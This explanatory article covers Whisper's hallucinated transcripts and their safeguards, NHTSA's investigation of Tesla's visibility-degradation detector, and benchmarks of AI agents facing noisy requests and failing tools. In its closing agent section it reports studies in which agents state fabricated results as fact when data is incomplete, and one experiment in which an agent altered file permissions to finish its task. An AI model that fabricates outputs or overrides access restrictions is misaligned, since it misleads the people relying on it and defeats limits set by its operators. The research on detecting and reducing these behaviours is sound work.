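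The retraining covered the heads with those three numbers in all 32 layers, or 96 heads, so the location is less precise than "three heads" suggests. Heads that share a number in different layers need not have related functions. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together also helped less than switching off head 1 alone, so their effects do not simply add up.

Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that a simple linear rule could detect invented words from the encoder's internal values, and that the signal was stronger in later layers. By shifting those values while the model ran, they reduced large-v3's rate of inventing words on non-speech sound from 86.9% to 27.3%.

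A model that invents fewer words may also miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech sound. It produced words for only 9.3% of everyday sounds, but recovered just 41.1% of short phrases that someone had really spoken, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on silence and spoken versions of the stock phrases. The best resulting model produced words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the phrases. However, its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.31 to 0.40, and it still produced words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

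Newer recognisers have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of noise recordings, and Funasr-ASR for 29.3%. The paper's own model, which learned to estimate how uncertain the sound was, did so for 4.5%. These rates can't be compared directly with Whisper's because they come from a different set of recordings. Wang and colleagues did compare Whisper directly with Conformer-CTC, which labels short slices of sound and can label a slice blank. Conformer-CTC produced text for 13.5% of the city sounds.

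### Whisper's own safeguards

The published code includes four checks to catch bad transcripts. Mintlify lists their default settings in its copy of the documentation.

**Average log-probability.** For a transcript of *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the software calculates

average log-probability = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

It rejects the transcript if the average log probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. In OpenAI's programming guide *Create transcription*, an ordinary sentence about a beach averages −0.29, or about 75% per token. This check catches garbled text in which no token was clearly the most likely at most steps.

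The check on average log probability misses fluent inventions. Suppose the decoder gives "thanks" a probability of 20% after a silence, then gives "for" and "watching" 95% each. The average is (−1.61 − 0.05 − 0.05)/3 = −0.57, so the phrase passes. The low probability of "thanks" was the only sign that there might be nothing to transcribe, and the two likely words after it raised the average. Correctly transcribed speech can hide an invention in the same way. If a window contains 40 correct tokens averaging −0.2 and 10 invented ones averaging −2, the average is −0.56. Like the classifiers that remained confident about damaged pictures, Whisper calculates its confidence from the same poor input as its answer.

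Searching harder for a probable transcript can make a recogniser invent words more often. Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the highest overall probability. When Barański and colleagues added noise before or after real speech, increasing the number of candidates from one to five raised the share of recordings with stock invented phrases from about 5% to 15%.

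**No-speech probability.** The software treats a window as silent if the no-speech marker has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1. This removes low-confidence text from silent windows. In tests by Radford and colleagues on seven collections of long recordings, it lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%. They required both conditions because the marker alone was not reliable enough. As a result, "thanks for watching" with an average log-probability of −0.57 stays in the transcript even if the no-speech probability is 0.95.

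The software calculates a **compression ratio** by dividing the text's original length by its compressed length. Repeated text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 suggests that the decoder is stuck in a loop. The sentence about the beach has a ratio of 1.24, so it passes. The check catches a phrase repeated until it fills the window but not one that appears once, and only 9% of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected from non-speech sound involved loops. It can also reject an accurate transcript of a repetitive song.

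If a transcript fails the log-probability or compression check, the software tries again at a higher temperature, first 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0. Temperature controls how randomly the decoder chooses tokens. At 0 it always takes the most probable one, and at higher settings it chooses less probable ones more often. This randomness can break a loop of repeated text. In *Experiments with Whisper ASR*, the GDELT Project switched off the retries for a television broadcast, and repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript.

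The retry doesn't run if an invention passes both checks. When it does run, the new text is less likely to loop but also less likely to be right, and if every attempt fails, the software can keep the last and most random one. Retries probably explain why Koenecke and colleagues got different inventions from the same recording even with the temperature set to 0. Their method relied on such differences to detect inventions, much like later methods that sample several answers. It would therefore have missed confident inventions that were the same both times, and they acknowledge that their count is probably too low for this reason.

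The checks can also interfere with one another. OpenAI once changed the code to save time by skipping retries for silent windows (SemanticDiff, *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments*). According to SemanticDiff's *Bugfix*, the new rule also treated some loops as silence. The software skipped the retry for those windows, but a later step did not count them as silent, so the loops could remain in the transcript.

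Some users don't have these checks. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, which companies use to run models for many customers, offers none of the three thresholds. According to OpenAI's documentation, its newer gpt-4o-transcribe also lacks the detailed output format in which the older service reports the figures that the thresholds are applied to.

### A voice-activity detector before the recogniser

Another approach is to remove silence and noise before passing the recording to Whisper. A voice-activity detector is a small, separate program that estimates which parts contain speech. Barański and colleagues compared two such detectors with other remedies, using speech with noise added before it, after it or both. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so it can exceed 100%.

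| Treatment | Recordings with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's optional silence-skipping setting | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Removing loops and stock phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero, then removing loops and stock phrases | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers detected invented text by searching for the same loops and phrases that the treatment removes. The word error rates, which are better evidence, show that a good detector helps far more than a poor one.

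Even a good detector lets some noise through. Wang and colleagues report that a version of the Silero detector correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds. A list of stock phrases is a useful second filter, but it can't safely include "thank you" because people often say it. Zolkepli found that such a list works best on sound already known to contain no speech.

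The main cost is lost speech, since Whisper cannot transcribe what the detector has removed. Let *q* be the probability that a stretch of sound contains speech, *h* the chance that Whisper invents text if it does not, *M* the loss from missing real words and *V* the loss from an invention. If Whisper transcribes real speech correctly, passing the stretch on is better when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*hV*.

If *h* = 0.4 and an invention is as bad as a gap, the software should send the recogniser anything with at least a 29% chance of being speech. If an invention is five times as bad, as it might be in a medical record, the threshold rises to 67%. A strict setting would protect speakers with long pauses from inventions, but it might also delete their words. The detectors that Koenecke and colleagues used to measure pauses counted very weak speech as non-vocal, so a filter based on them could remove it.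 Software can limit this harm by marking the time of each removed stretch in the transcript, so that a reader knows where to listen to the original.

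## Tesla's detector for blinded cameras

Transcription software can discard a bad result and try again, but a car that loses its view at motorway speed has only a few seconds to detect the problem and alert the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. It relies on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can obscure much of their view. Separate software, called the degradation detection system, is meant to detect this and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 whether it does so in time.

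### The investigation

Older Teslas used both cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 Tesla began moving to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the company developed the detector as part of this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. On November 28, 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the detector the next day. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) announced a separate audit of Tesla's crash reports, because Tesla had submitted many of them several months or more after the crashes.

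NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on October 17, 2024, because of four crashes in poor visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that a 2021 Model Y killed a pedestrian in one of them and that the other three involved Model 3s. In its first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA defined the suspected defect as a failure of FSD to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 it had narrowed the definition to a failure of the detector to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver.

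On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and begins with nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the opening document, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA lists six more recent incidents it intends to examine.

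NHTSA's second letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), was sent on July 2 and contains 24 requests, with a deadline of August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of them. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the detector's timing, its error counts and the colour of its alert. There is no sign so far of a published answer, a recall or a closure. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), which appeared after another Tesla crash on October 13, still treats the analysis as open.

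### What NHTSA has found so far

NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect, but it found that in the crashes it has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the first letter revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system missed the loss of visibility or warned the driver too late. NHTSA found that in each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

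Glare can therefore cause two failures at once. An empty road and a road hidden by glare may both produce a picture with no car in it, and the driving software needs the detector to tell them apart. Without an alert, the car carries on as if the road were clear.

Tesla examined the nine crashes and estimated that its update may have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. This estimate comes from the company under investigation, and Tesla did not say the update would have prevented those three crashes. Even so, the estimate implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA says its concern covers the detector "both as originally deployed and later updated". In March, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

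Nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often the detector fails, because investigators started from crashes and have no count of the times it worked. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, which would help in estimating the number of crashes per mile.

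### How quickly an alert must come

For each kind of poor visibility that FSD can recognise, NHTSA asks Tesla for four intervals:

- from the moment an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged;
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and whether the car brakes, slows or steers before it hands over control. The July letter contains no measurements of the intervals.

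A calculation shows why a second or two matters. The figures here are illustrations and do not come from a Tesla. If a car travels at speed *v*, the driver takes time *t* to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate *a*, the distance needed to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 45 metres before braking starts and another 75 metres before it stops, or 120 metres in total. If the alert comes 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, only 15 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 27 m/s.

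If a cloud of dust begins 200 metres before a stopped car, the detector must alert the driver within the first 80 metres, or about 2.7 seconds.

| Time from entering the dust to the alert | Distance left at the alert | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 140 m | Stops with 20 m to spare |
| 3 seconds | 110 m | Hits the car at 11 m/s |
| 4 seconds | 80 m | Hits the car at 22 m/s |
| 5 seconds | 50 m | Hits the car at 29 m/s |

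The figures in the table are for an attentive driver who brakes hard as soon as the alert appears. A driver who can't see the stopped car might only take hold of the wheel and look for the reason for the alert. If the driver needs 3 seconds to react, the stopping distance rises to 165 metres, and the detector has to alert the driver within 1.2 seconds.

A collision warning has to detect an obstacle first, but a detector for poor visibility can warn as soon as the view deteriorates, even if the road ahead is empty. It loses this advantage if its alert comes only just before impact.

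If FSD switches off as soon as it alerts the driver, nobody controls the car for the 45 metres it covers while the driver reacts. FSD could stay on, but then software with a poor view would remain in control. It would be better for FSD to keep to the lane and slow down until the driver takes over. At 20 m/s, the same driver needs only 63 metres to stop. Braking in fog may surprise the driver behind, so this fallback works best when the car starts slowing early and brakes gently.

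### Missed fog and false alarms

A detector can miss a real loss of visibility (a false negative) or give an alert when visibility is good (a false positive). Most detectors calculate a score and give an alert when it passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, they detect more real fog but also produce more false positives.

NHTSA asks Tesla for the confidence threshold that triggers each alert. It also asks for the number of correct alerts, false alarms, correct decisions not to alert, and missed alerts for two versions of the software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Finally, it asks how many examples in the training and test data showed fog, glare or airborne dust.

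The reason for wanting all four counts is that poor visibility is rare. Suppose, as another illustration, that visibility is degraded 1% of the time, and that a detector catches 95% of these cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of the others. Over 10,000 minutes of driving, it produces these results:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes of degraded visibility | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 minutes of good visibility | 198 | 9,702 |

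Only 95 of the 293 alerts, or 32%, are right. False alarms outnumber correct alerts because there are 99 times as many clear minutes in which to make them. In general, if a share *b* of the time is degraded, the detector catches a share *s* of it and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alerts that are right is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, the base rate. On a coast that is foggy 10% of the time, 84% of the same detector's alerts would be right. A driver in a sunny inland town might therefore reasonably stop trusting a warning that a driver on the coast finds useful.

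The problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. This detector is right in 98% of the 10,000 minutes, but one that never gave an alert would be right in 99% of them. A company that judged detectors only by their accuracy on ordinary driving could prefer the one that never alerts.

If drivers complain about false alarms, engineers can raise the threshold. With invented but plausible error rates, the trade might look like this:

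| Threshold | Degraded minutes caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 9,900 clear minutes | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Medium | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| High | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The high threshold makes the alerts more believable but raises the number of missed minutes from 5 to 40. NHTSA asks about this tradeoff by requesting a list of every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the braking they cause, along with any effect on the number of correct detections.

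### Braking for nothing

Tesla drivers have experienced many related false alarms, known as "phantom braking", in which cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. NHTSA investigated the problem for more than four years. Its *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years, including cars using Tesla's simpler cruise control. Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 miles an hour within 1 to 3 seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

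NHTSA received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's own records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900, but NHTSA identified no collisions. In February and March 2022, Tesla released updates aimed at the problem, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, though it said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

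The contrast with the visibility crashes suggests that a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, so the cost rule favours a low threshold. The comparison is rough, because phantom braking may not have involved the degradation detector, and publicity influenced when people complained. Unnecessary braking can also be more dangerous in other vehicles. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article for truck drivers, describes a separate investigation into Freightliner trucks, in which some false activations stopped a truck completely in its lane.

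### Warning a driver who may not be watching

A company can also respond to false alarms by making each one less annoying. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. In its July letter, NHTSA states that Tesla made this change and asks why. It also asks for any tests of how the change affected safety and drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene.

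The letter gives no reason for the change, so false alarms are only one possible explanation. A yellow message without a sound suits a detector that is usually wrong, because ignoring the message does little harm. It works poorly in a real emergency, because a driver looking at a mirror or a phone can hear a chime but may not see a message, and yellow usually signals less urgency than red. The softer alert would not change the detector's counts of hits and misses, but drivers would take longer to react.

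Different alerts for different levels of certainty would reduce this conflict. With the illustrative figures above, the car could show a silent yellow message and begin to slow down at the low threshold, which catches 95% of the degraded minutes. It could keep the red display and the chime for the high threshold, where 86% of alerts are right. Drivers would then have more reason to believe the loud alert, and the car would still respond to most of the fog that the loud alert misses. NHTSA has asked for a full list of Tesla's alerts, including whether drivers can swipe them away or turn them off. For each crash, it also asks how many alerts were visual, how many had a sound and how many never reached the driver.

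FSD has to rely on the driver, whereas some robotaxis can call on remote staff. NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. Digital Trends describes automation complacency, the tendency of people to become less vigilant when a machine handles routine work smoothly. In the October crash, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing shows that poor visibility was a cause. But if his account is right, a silent message on the screen could not have helped him.

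Drivers' expectations also affect how they respond to an alert, because a driver who believes the system works in all conditions has less reason to treat a yellow message as a request to take over. NHTSA quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more automation than the system has. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla's website says that the driver must supervise, but in smaller print at the bottom of the page.

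### Cameras alone or with radar

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's argument for removing radar, which was that cameras had become so good that radar was adding more noise than information. The argument has some force, because a simple radar has difficulty distinguishing a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge. It may report an obstacle where a camera correctly shows an open road. The software then has to choose between the two readings, and either choice can be wrong. Using only cameras avoids this conflict between sensors.

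NHTSA found that some of the phantom-braking behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The timing does not prove that the change was the cause. But the records count against the idea that removing radar solved the problem of false obstacles, and they do not support the claim that it made braking more reliable.

Musk also argued that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. People can drive in fog by slowing down. At 10 m/s, the driver in the earlier illustration needs only 23 metres to stop, so a view of 30 metres is enough. A car with only cameras could do the same if it recognised how little it could see, but the crashes cast doubt on that ability.

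Clearer camera images could reduce the need for a warning. In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed "direct photon counting", which it claimed eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The name suggests software that works from the sensor's raw measurements of light instead of a processed picture, in which bright areas may turn uniformly white. This could recover detail around a low sun, but it would help less in thick fog or dust, which scatter the light from an object before it reaches the lens. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have the feature. It has also asked whether Tesla adjusted the detector's thresholds because of the feature. This matters because a detector tuned to one kind of picture may misjudge another.

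Radar can complement cameras because it fails for different reasons. Glare does not affect radio waves, and they pass through fog and dust much better than visible light does. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, also works in the dark, although thick fog scatters its light. Jalopnik argues that Tesla should use sensors that perceive more than people can, and points out that many ordinary cars already use radar for cruise control.

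Suppose that in fog the cameras miss a car ahead once in 10 times and the radar misses it once in 20, for unrelated reasons. Both then miss it only once in 200 times. To get that miss rate, the system has to react when either sensor reports an obstacle, so it also reacts to false alarms from either one. If it reacts only when both sensors agree, false alarms become rare, but it misses more real cars than either sensor would alone. A second sensor can improve the trade-off between misses and false alarms, but it does not remove it.

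Musk wrote in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek. The summary argues that this objection is now hard to defend because high-resolution radar has become common. Musk has also acknowledged that cameras have trouble spotting small animals on dark roads, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

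During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA now wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments, because the document appears relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek (2026) reports that the title had never appeared in public before the July letter. The document's contents are still unpublished, and the title alone is weak evidence that Tesla knew of a danger.

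Radar could also help the detector itself. If the radar shows a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras don't, the cameras may be blinded even if the picture looks normal. The car could slow down and alert the driver without first determining which sensor is right. Radar can't read traffic lights or lane markings, and this check works only when there is something for the radar to detect. A car with both sensors would still need another way to recognise fog on an empty road.

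## Software agents given unclear requests and failing tools

Tesla's detector has to assess how well a car's cameras can see the road. An agent that books flights or searches company records works mostly with text, and noise can come from the person who sets the task or from the tools the agent uses.

An agent works in a loop. Suppose a customer writes, "Move my Friday flight to the next day." The language model reads the request along with descriptions of its tools. It chooses a tool and fills in the arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a booking number and a date. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the output to the model's context. The model reads the output, then either calls another tool or answers the customer.

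Noise can enter at every step. The request may be unclear because the customer has two flights on Friday, or two tools may have nearly the same description. A tool may return an error message, a list with half the flights missing, or a price from last week. A mistake stays in the history, so the model may base later actions on it.

### Noise types from user logs

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied many records of people using agents. They labelled problems by hand, counted them, and kept the types that were common and harmful. User noise includes ambiguous, contradictory or irrelevant instructions, changes of topic, and questions that probe the limits of the agent's knowledge. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete replies, wrong facts, misleading content and excess material.

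The researchers then had a language model add these types of noise to existing tests. They tuned its instructions to reduce a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The results therefore reflect demanding conditions rather than typical ones.

They tested 24 models, and nearly all did worse with noise. On average, the models lost 20.8% of their original success rate. Averaging the listed scores separately for each test gives this picture:

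| Test | No added noise | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 64% | 56% | 42% |
| Deliveries, shops and travel (VitaBench) | 41% | 33% | 32% |
| Answering questions by searching | 36% | Not tested | 29% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. Their explanation is that a model can often work out what a badly worded request means, but it can't work out a fact that a tool failed to return. This fits the customer-service results well, but on VitaBench the two kinds of noise did almost equal harm. Contradictory instructions were the most damaging type of user noise, while ambiguous ones did little harm. Failed calls were the most damaging type of tool noise. For most models, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the start or the end.

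### Typing errors in patients' messages

Models do not always recover the meaning of a badly written message. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether changing non-medical details in a message alters the treatment that language models recommend. The changes included typing errors, extra white space, missing gender markers, and uncertain, dramatic or informal language, according to Zewe in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. Medical Economics reports that the study tested four models on cases from oncology, dermatology and general medicine, for which clinicians had already supplied the correct answers.

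The noise made the models less accurate. HealthDay (2025) reports that they also became more likely to advise patients to care for themselves, and that their recommendations for women changed more often. Doctors' judgments did not change in a follow-up study that was still under review, which suggests that the messages still contained the information needed for a good decision.

Wrongly telling a patient to stay at home can delay treatment, while an unnecessary appointment usually wastes only time and money. A service could correct the spelling and spacing in a patient's message, give the model both the original and corrected versions, and pass the case to a clinician if the two answers differ. This would double the computing needed, and it wouldn't suit dramatic language, since a patient's alarm may be medically relevant.

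Meaningful but irrelevant statements can also cause errors. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (2025) describes a test built from exam-style medical questions. Adding a mention of an unrelated illness, or a clinical word used in its everyday sense, reduced accuracy by up to 17.9%. Neither extra medical training nor access to reference documents removed the effect.

### Finding the stage that failed

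An agent's final error may not show where the trouble began. If a confusing name leads a model to choose the wrong tool, the model will probably also supply the wrong arguments, and the tool may then return an error. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, looked for the first failure by dividing a tool call into five stages:

1. choosing the tool;
2. understanding its name, description and required format;
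3. filling in the arguments;
4. interpreting the reply or error message;
5. completing the whole task.

The study tested seven models with 16 simulated tools whose outputs never vary. Each model attempted 48 tasks under 14 types of disturbance, each at three strengths, for a total of 2,016 attempts. Each model also attempted the undisturbed tasks four times, once for each group of disturbances, which added 192 attempts. At 2,208 attempts per model, the seven models made 15,456 attempts.

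| Part disturbed | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.9% |
| Tool names and descriptions | An unfamiliar name for a weather tool | 91.8% |
| The user's request | Indirect or contradictory wording | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | A timeout | 68.8% |
| The tool's output | Missing or altered information | 45.5% |

Disturbed output did the most harm because the model had to reconstruct the answer from damaged evidence. Zheng and colleagues traced only 0.3% of these failures to an earlier stage. Missing information was the hardest type of disturbance, with a success rate of 14.2%. The reported averages imply a combined success rate of about 61% for altered output and output with competing answers.

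The 14.2% figure partly reflects the scoring, which gives credit only for the original answer. A model that correctly reported the information as missing would score nothing. A person who checked 60 of the cases with missing information judged the answer at least partly recoverable in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the most severely damaged ones. The best model still solved only 27.8% of the cases with missing information.

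Failed tool calls did more harm than other tool noise in AgentNoiseBench, but less than disturbed output in ToolRobustBench. This may be because a model can succeed in ToolRobustBench by correctly identifying that a single call failed, while an agent in AgentNoiseBench still has to finish a longer task.

Knowing the stage at which an agent fails helps engineers choose a remedy. In a small test with GPT-5.4 mini, listing familiar names beside the confusing ones raised success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. For unclear requests, Zheng and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step about the arguments. Success stayed at 21 of 30 because the model was choosing the wrong tool before it reached the arguments.

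### Long tasks and retries

A small failure rate becomes serious when a task needs many calls. If each of 20 calls has a 10% chance of failing, all of them succeed in 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of runs. With one retry, a call fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time when the attempts are independent. The agent then completes 0.99²⁰, or 82%, of its runs. In general, if an attempt fails with probability *f*, the agent can retry each call *r* times and the task needs *n* calls, the chance of completing it is

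(1 − *f*ʳ⁺¹)ⁿ.

| Retries per call | 20 calls, 10% of attempts fail | 20 calls, 30% of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.1% |
| One | 82% | 15% |
| Two | 98% | 58% |
| Three | 99.8% | 85% |

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested how tool failures affected one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The model had to fill gaps in a course timetable while keeping within limits such as total price, and the test software rejected tool calls at random, at a rate of either 10% or 30%. The 10% rate noticeably lowered scores at every task length and difficulty, and the 30% rate lowered them further. Scores fell most on timetables with more gaps and more misleading options.

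On the full benchmark without rejections, this model averaged 156 steps per task. If each step makes one call, a 10% rejection rate means about 16 interruptions per task. Because the rejections were random, a second attempt would usually have worked. The lower scores suggest that the model did not always try again, or that the interruptions disrupted its plan.

Retrying doesn't help when a fault is permanent, such as when a file does not exist. If 10% of calls fail at first and a quarter of those failures are permanent, at least 2.5% of calls will fail however often the agent retries, so its chance of completing 20 calls is at most 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. When a fault is permanent, the agent should find another source for the information or report that it is unavailable.

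Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents with temporary faults and with denied file access. The temporary faults were timeouts, network errors and locked databases, which cleared on half of the retries, and the agents completed 55% to 60% of the tasks with these faults correctly. When the operating system denied access to a file, they completed only 6.6% correctly. Letting one agent, DeepSeek-V4, change the file's permissions raised its success rate on these tasks from 9.7% to 81.9%. In a real system, however, someone may have restricted the file on purpose, and an agent that removes the restriction could do more harm than one that stops.

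A retry can also prolong the fault that caused it, as in Google's example of the overloaded server. If an agent retries up to three times and a fraction *f* of attempts fail, the average number of requests per call is 1 + *f* + *f*² + *f*³. This is 1.1 when 10% of attempts fail, 1.9 when half fail and 4 when all fail, so the agent sends the most requests when the service is least able to handle them. If another program also retries on the agent's behalf and each makes up to four attempts, one call can produce 16 requests. Engineers can reduce the load by limiting the number of retries, lengthening the wait before each one, and varying the waits randomly so that many agents don't retry at the same moment.

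An error message could include advice about retrying. For example, when a service rejects requests that come too quickly, an immediate retry only adds another request. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of four programs that run language models and two that pass requests to them. None of the six rewrote or annotated failed tool results, so any advice had to come from the tool or the agent's own software. Models usually understand a clear message. In ToolRobustBench, they correctly judged whether a failed call was worth retrying 94.9% of the time.

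### Visible errors and plausible wrong answers

An agent has no reason to retry a call that appears to have worked. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, introduced one fault per run into tasks such as travel booking and share trading. The six models tested treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a believable wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs when the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms.

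Kaynar and colleagues separately counted correct answers, false answers stated as fact, and honest failures, in which the agent reported a problem or gave no result.

| Fault | Correct | False answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Access denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the faulty call the same and varied only the tool's reply. False answers occurred in 35.2% of runs when the reply was incomplete data and in 16.0% when it was an explicit refusal.

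General instructions helped little with silent faults. When Kraishan told two versions of one model to check every result, their detection rate for wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was incomplete. An agent can follow such an instruction and still be wrong if it doesn't detect that data is missing.

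The same researchers also added a monitor, made up of a stronger language model and code that checked the agent's answer against the tools' replies. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With incomplete data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor supervised the agent's steps only after an error appeared, but missing rows produced no visible error, and a total calculated from half the rows still matches the rows the agent received. If the tool had labelled its reply "4 of 8 rows", the agent and the monitor could both have seen that rows were missing. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend that tools return information with its source, age and status.

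The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' written reasoning, false answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that reasoning models reported faults 9.3 percentage points less often than related models without a reasoning phase, although they changed their next action more often and recovered about equally well. The reporting measure relied on what the models wrote, so it would have missed problems they detected but did not mention. Wang and colleagues observed reasoning models building elaborate explanations around noise. They judged these models less robust in most settings, but their listed scores do not clearly support that. With tool noise, reasoning models lost a smaller share of their success in customer service (31%, compared with 38% for other models) but a larger share in search (22%, compared with 18%).

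### Training agents on noise

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) added noise to an agent's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and learns to favor the actions from its better attempts. The agent made 64 attempts per task, all of them clean early in training and up to half of them noisy later. Whenever the success rates on clean and noisy attempts came within 5 percentage points, the system made the noise more frequent and more severe.

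The method scores each attempt against others of the same kind:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose 60% of clean attempts and 20% of noisy ones succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If clean and noisy attempts are scored in separate groups, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, a noisy success scores (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and a clean success scores (1 − 0.6)/0.49 = 0.8. In a single group with equal numbers of both, each success would score 1.2. Separate groups therefore give the model more credit for succeeding in noise and penalise it less for failing there.

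The table shows average success across six kinds of task, weighted equally. Clean training is the method Chen and colleagues built on, without the noise.

| Model | Training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Clean | 28.6% | 22.1% |
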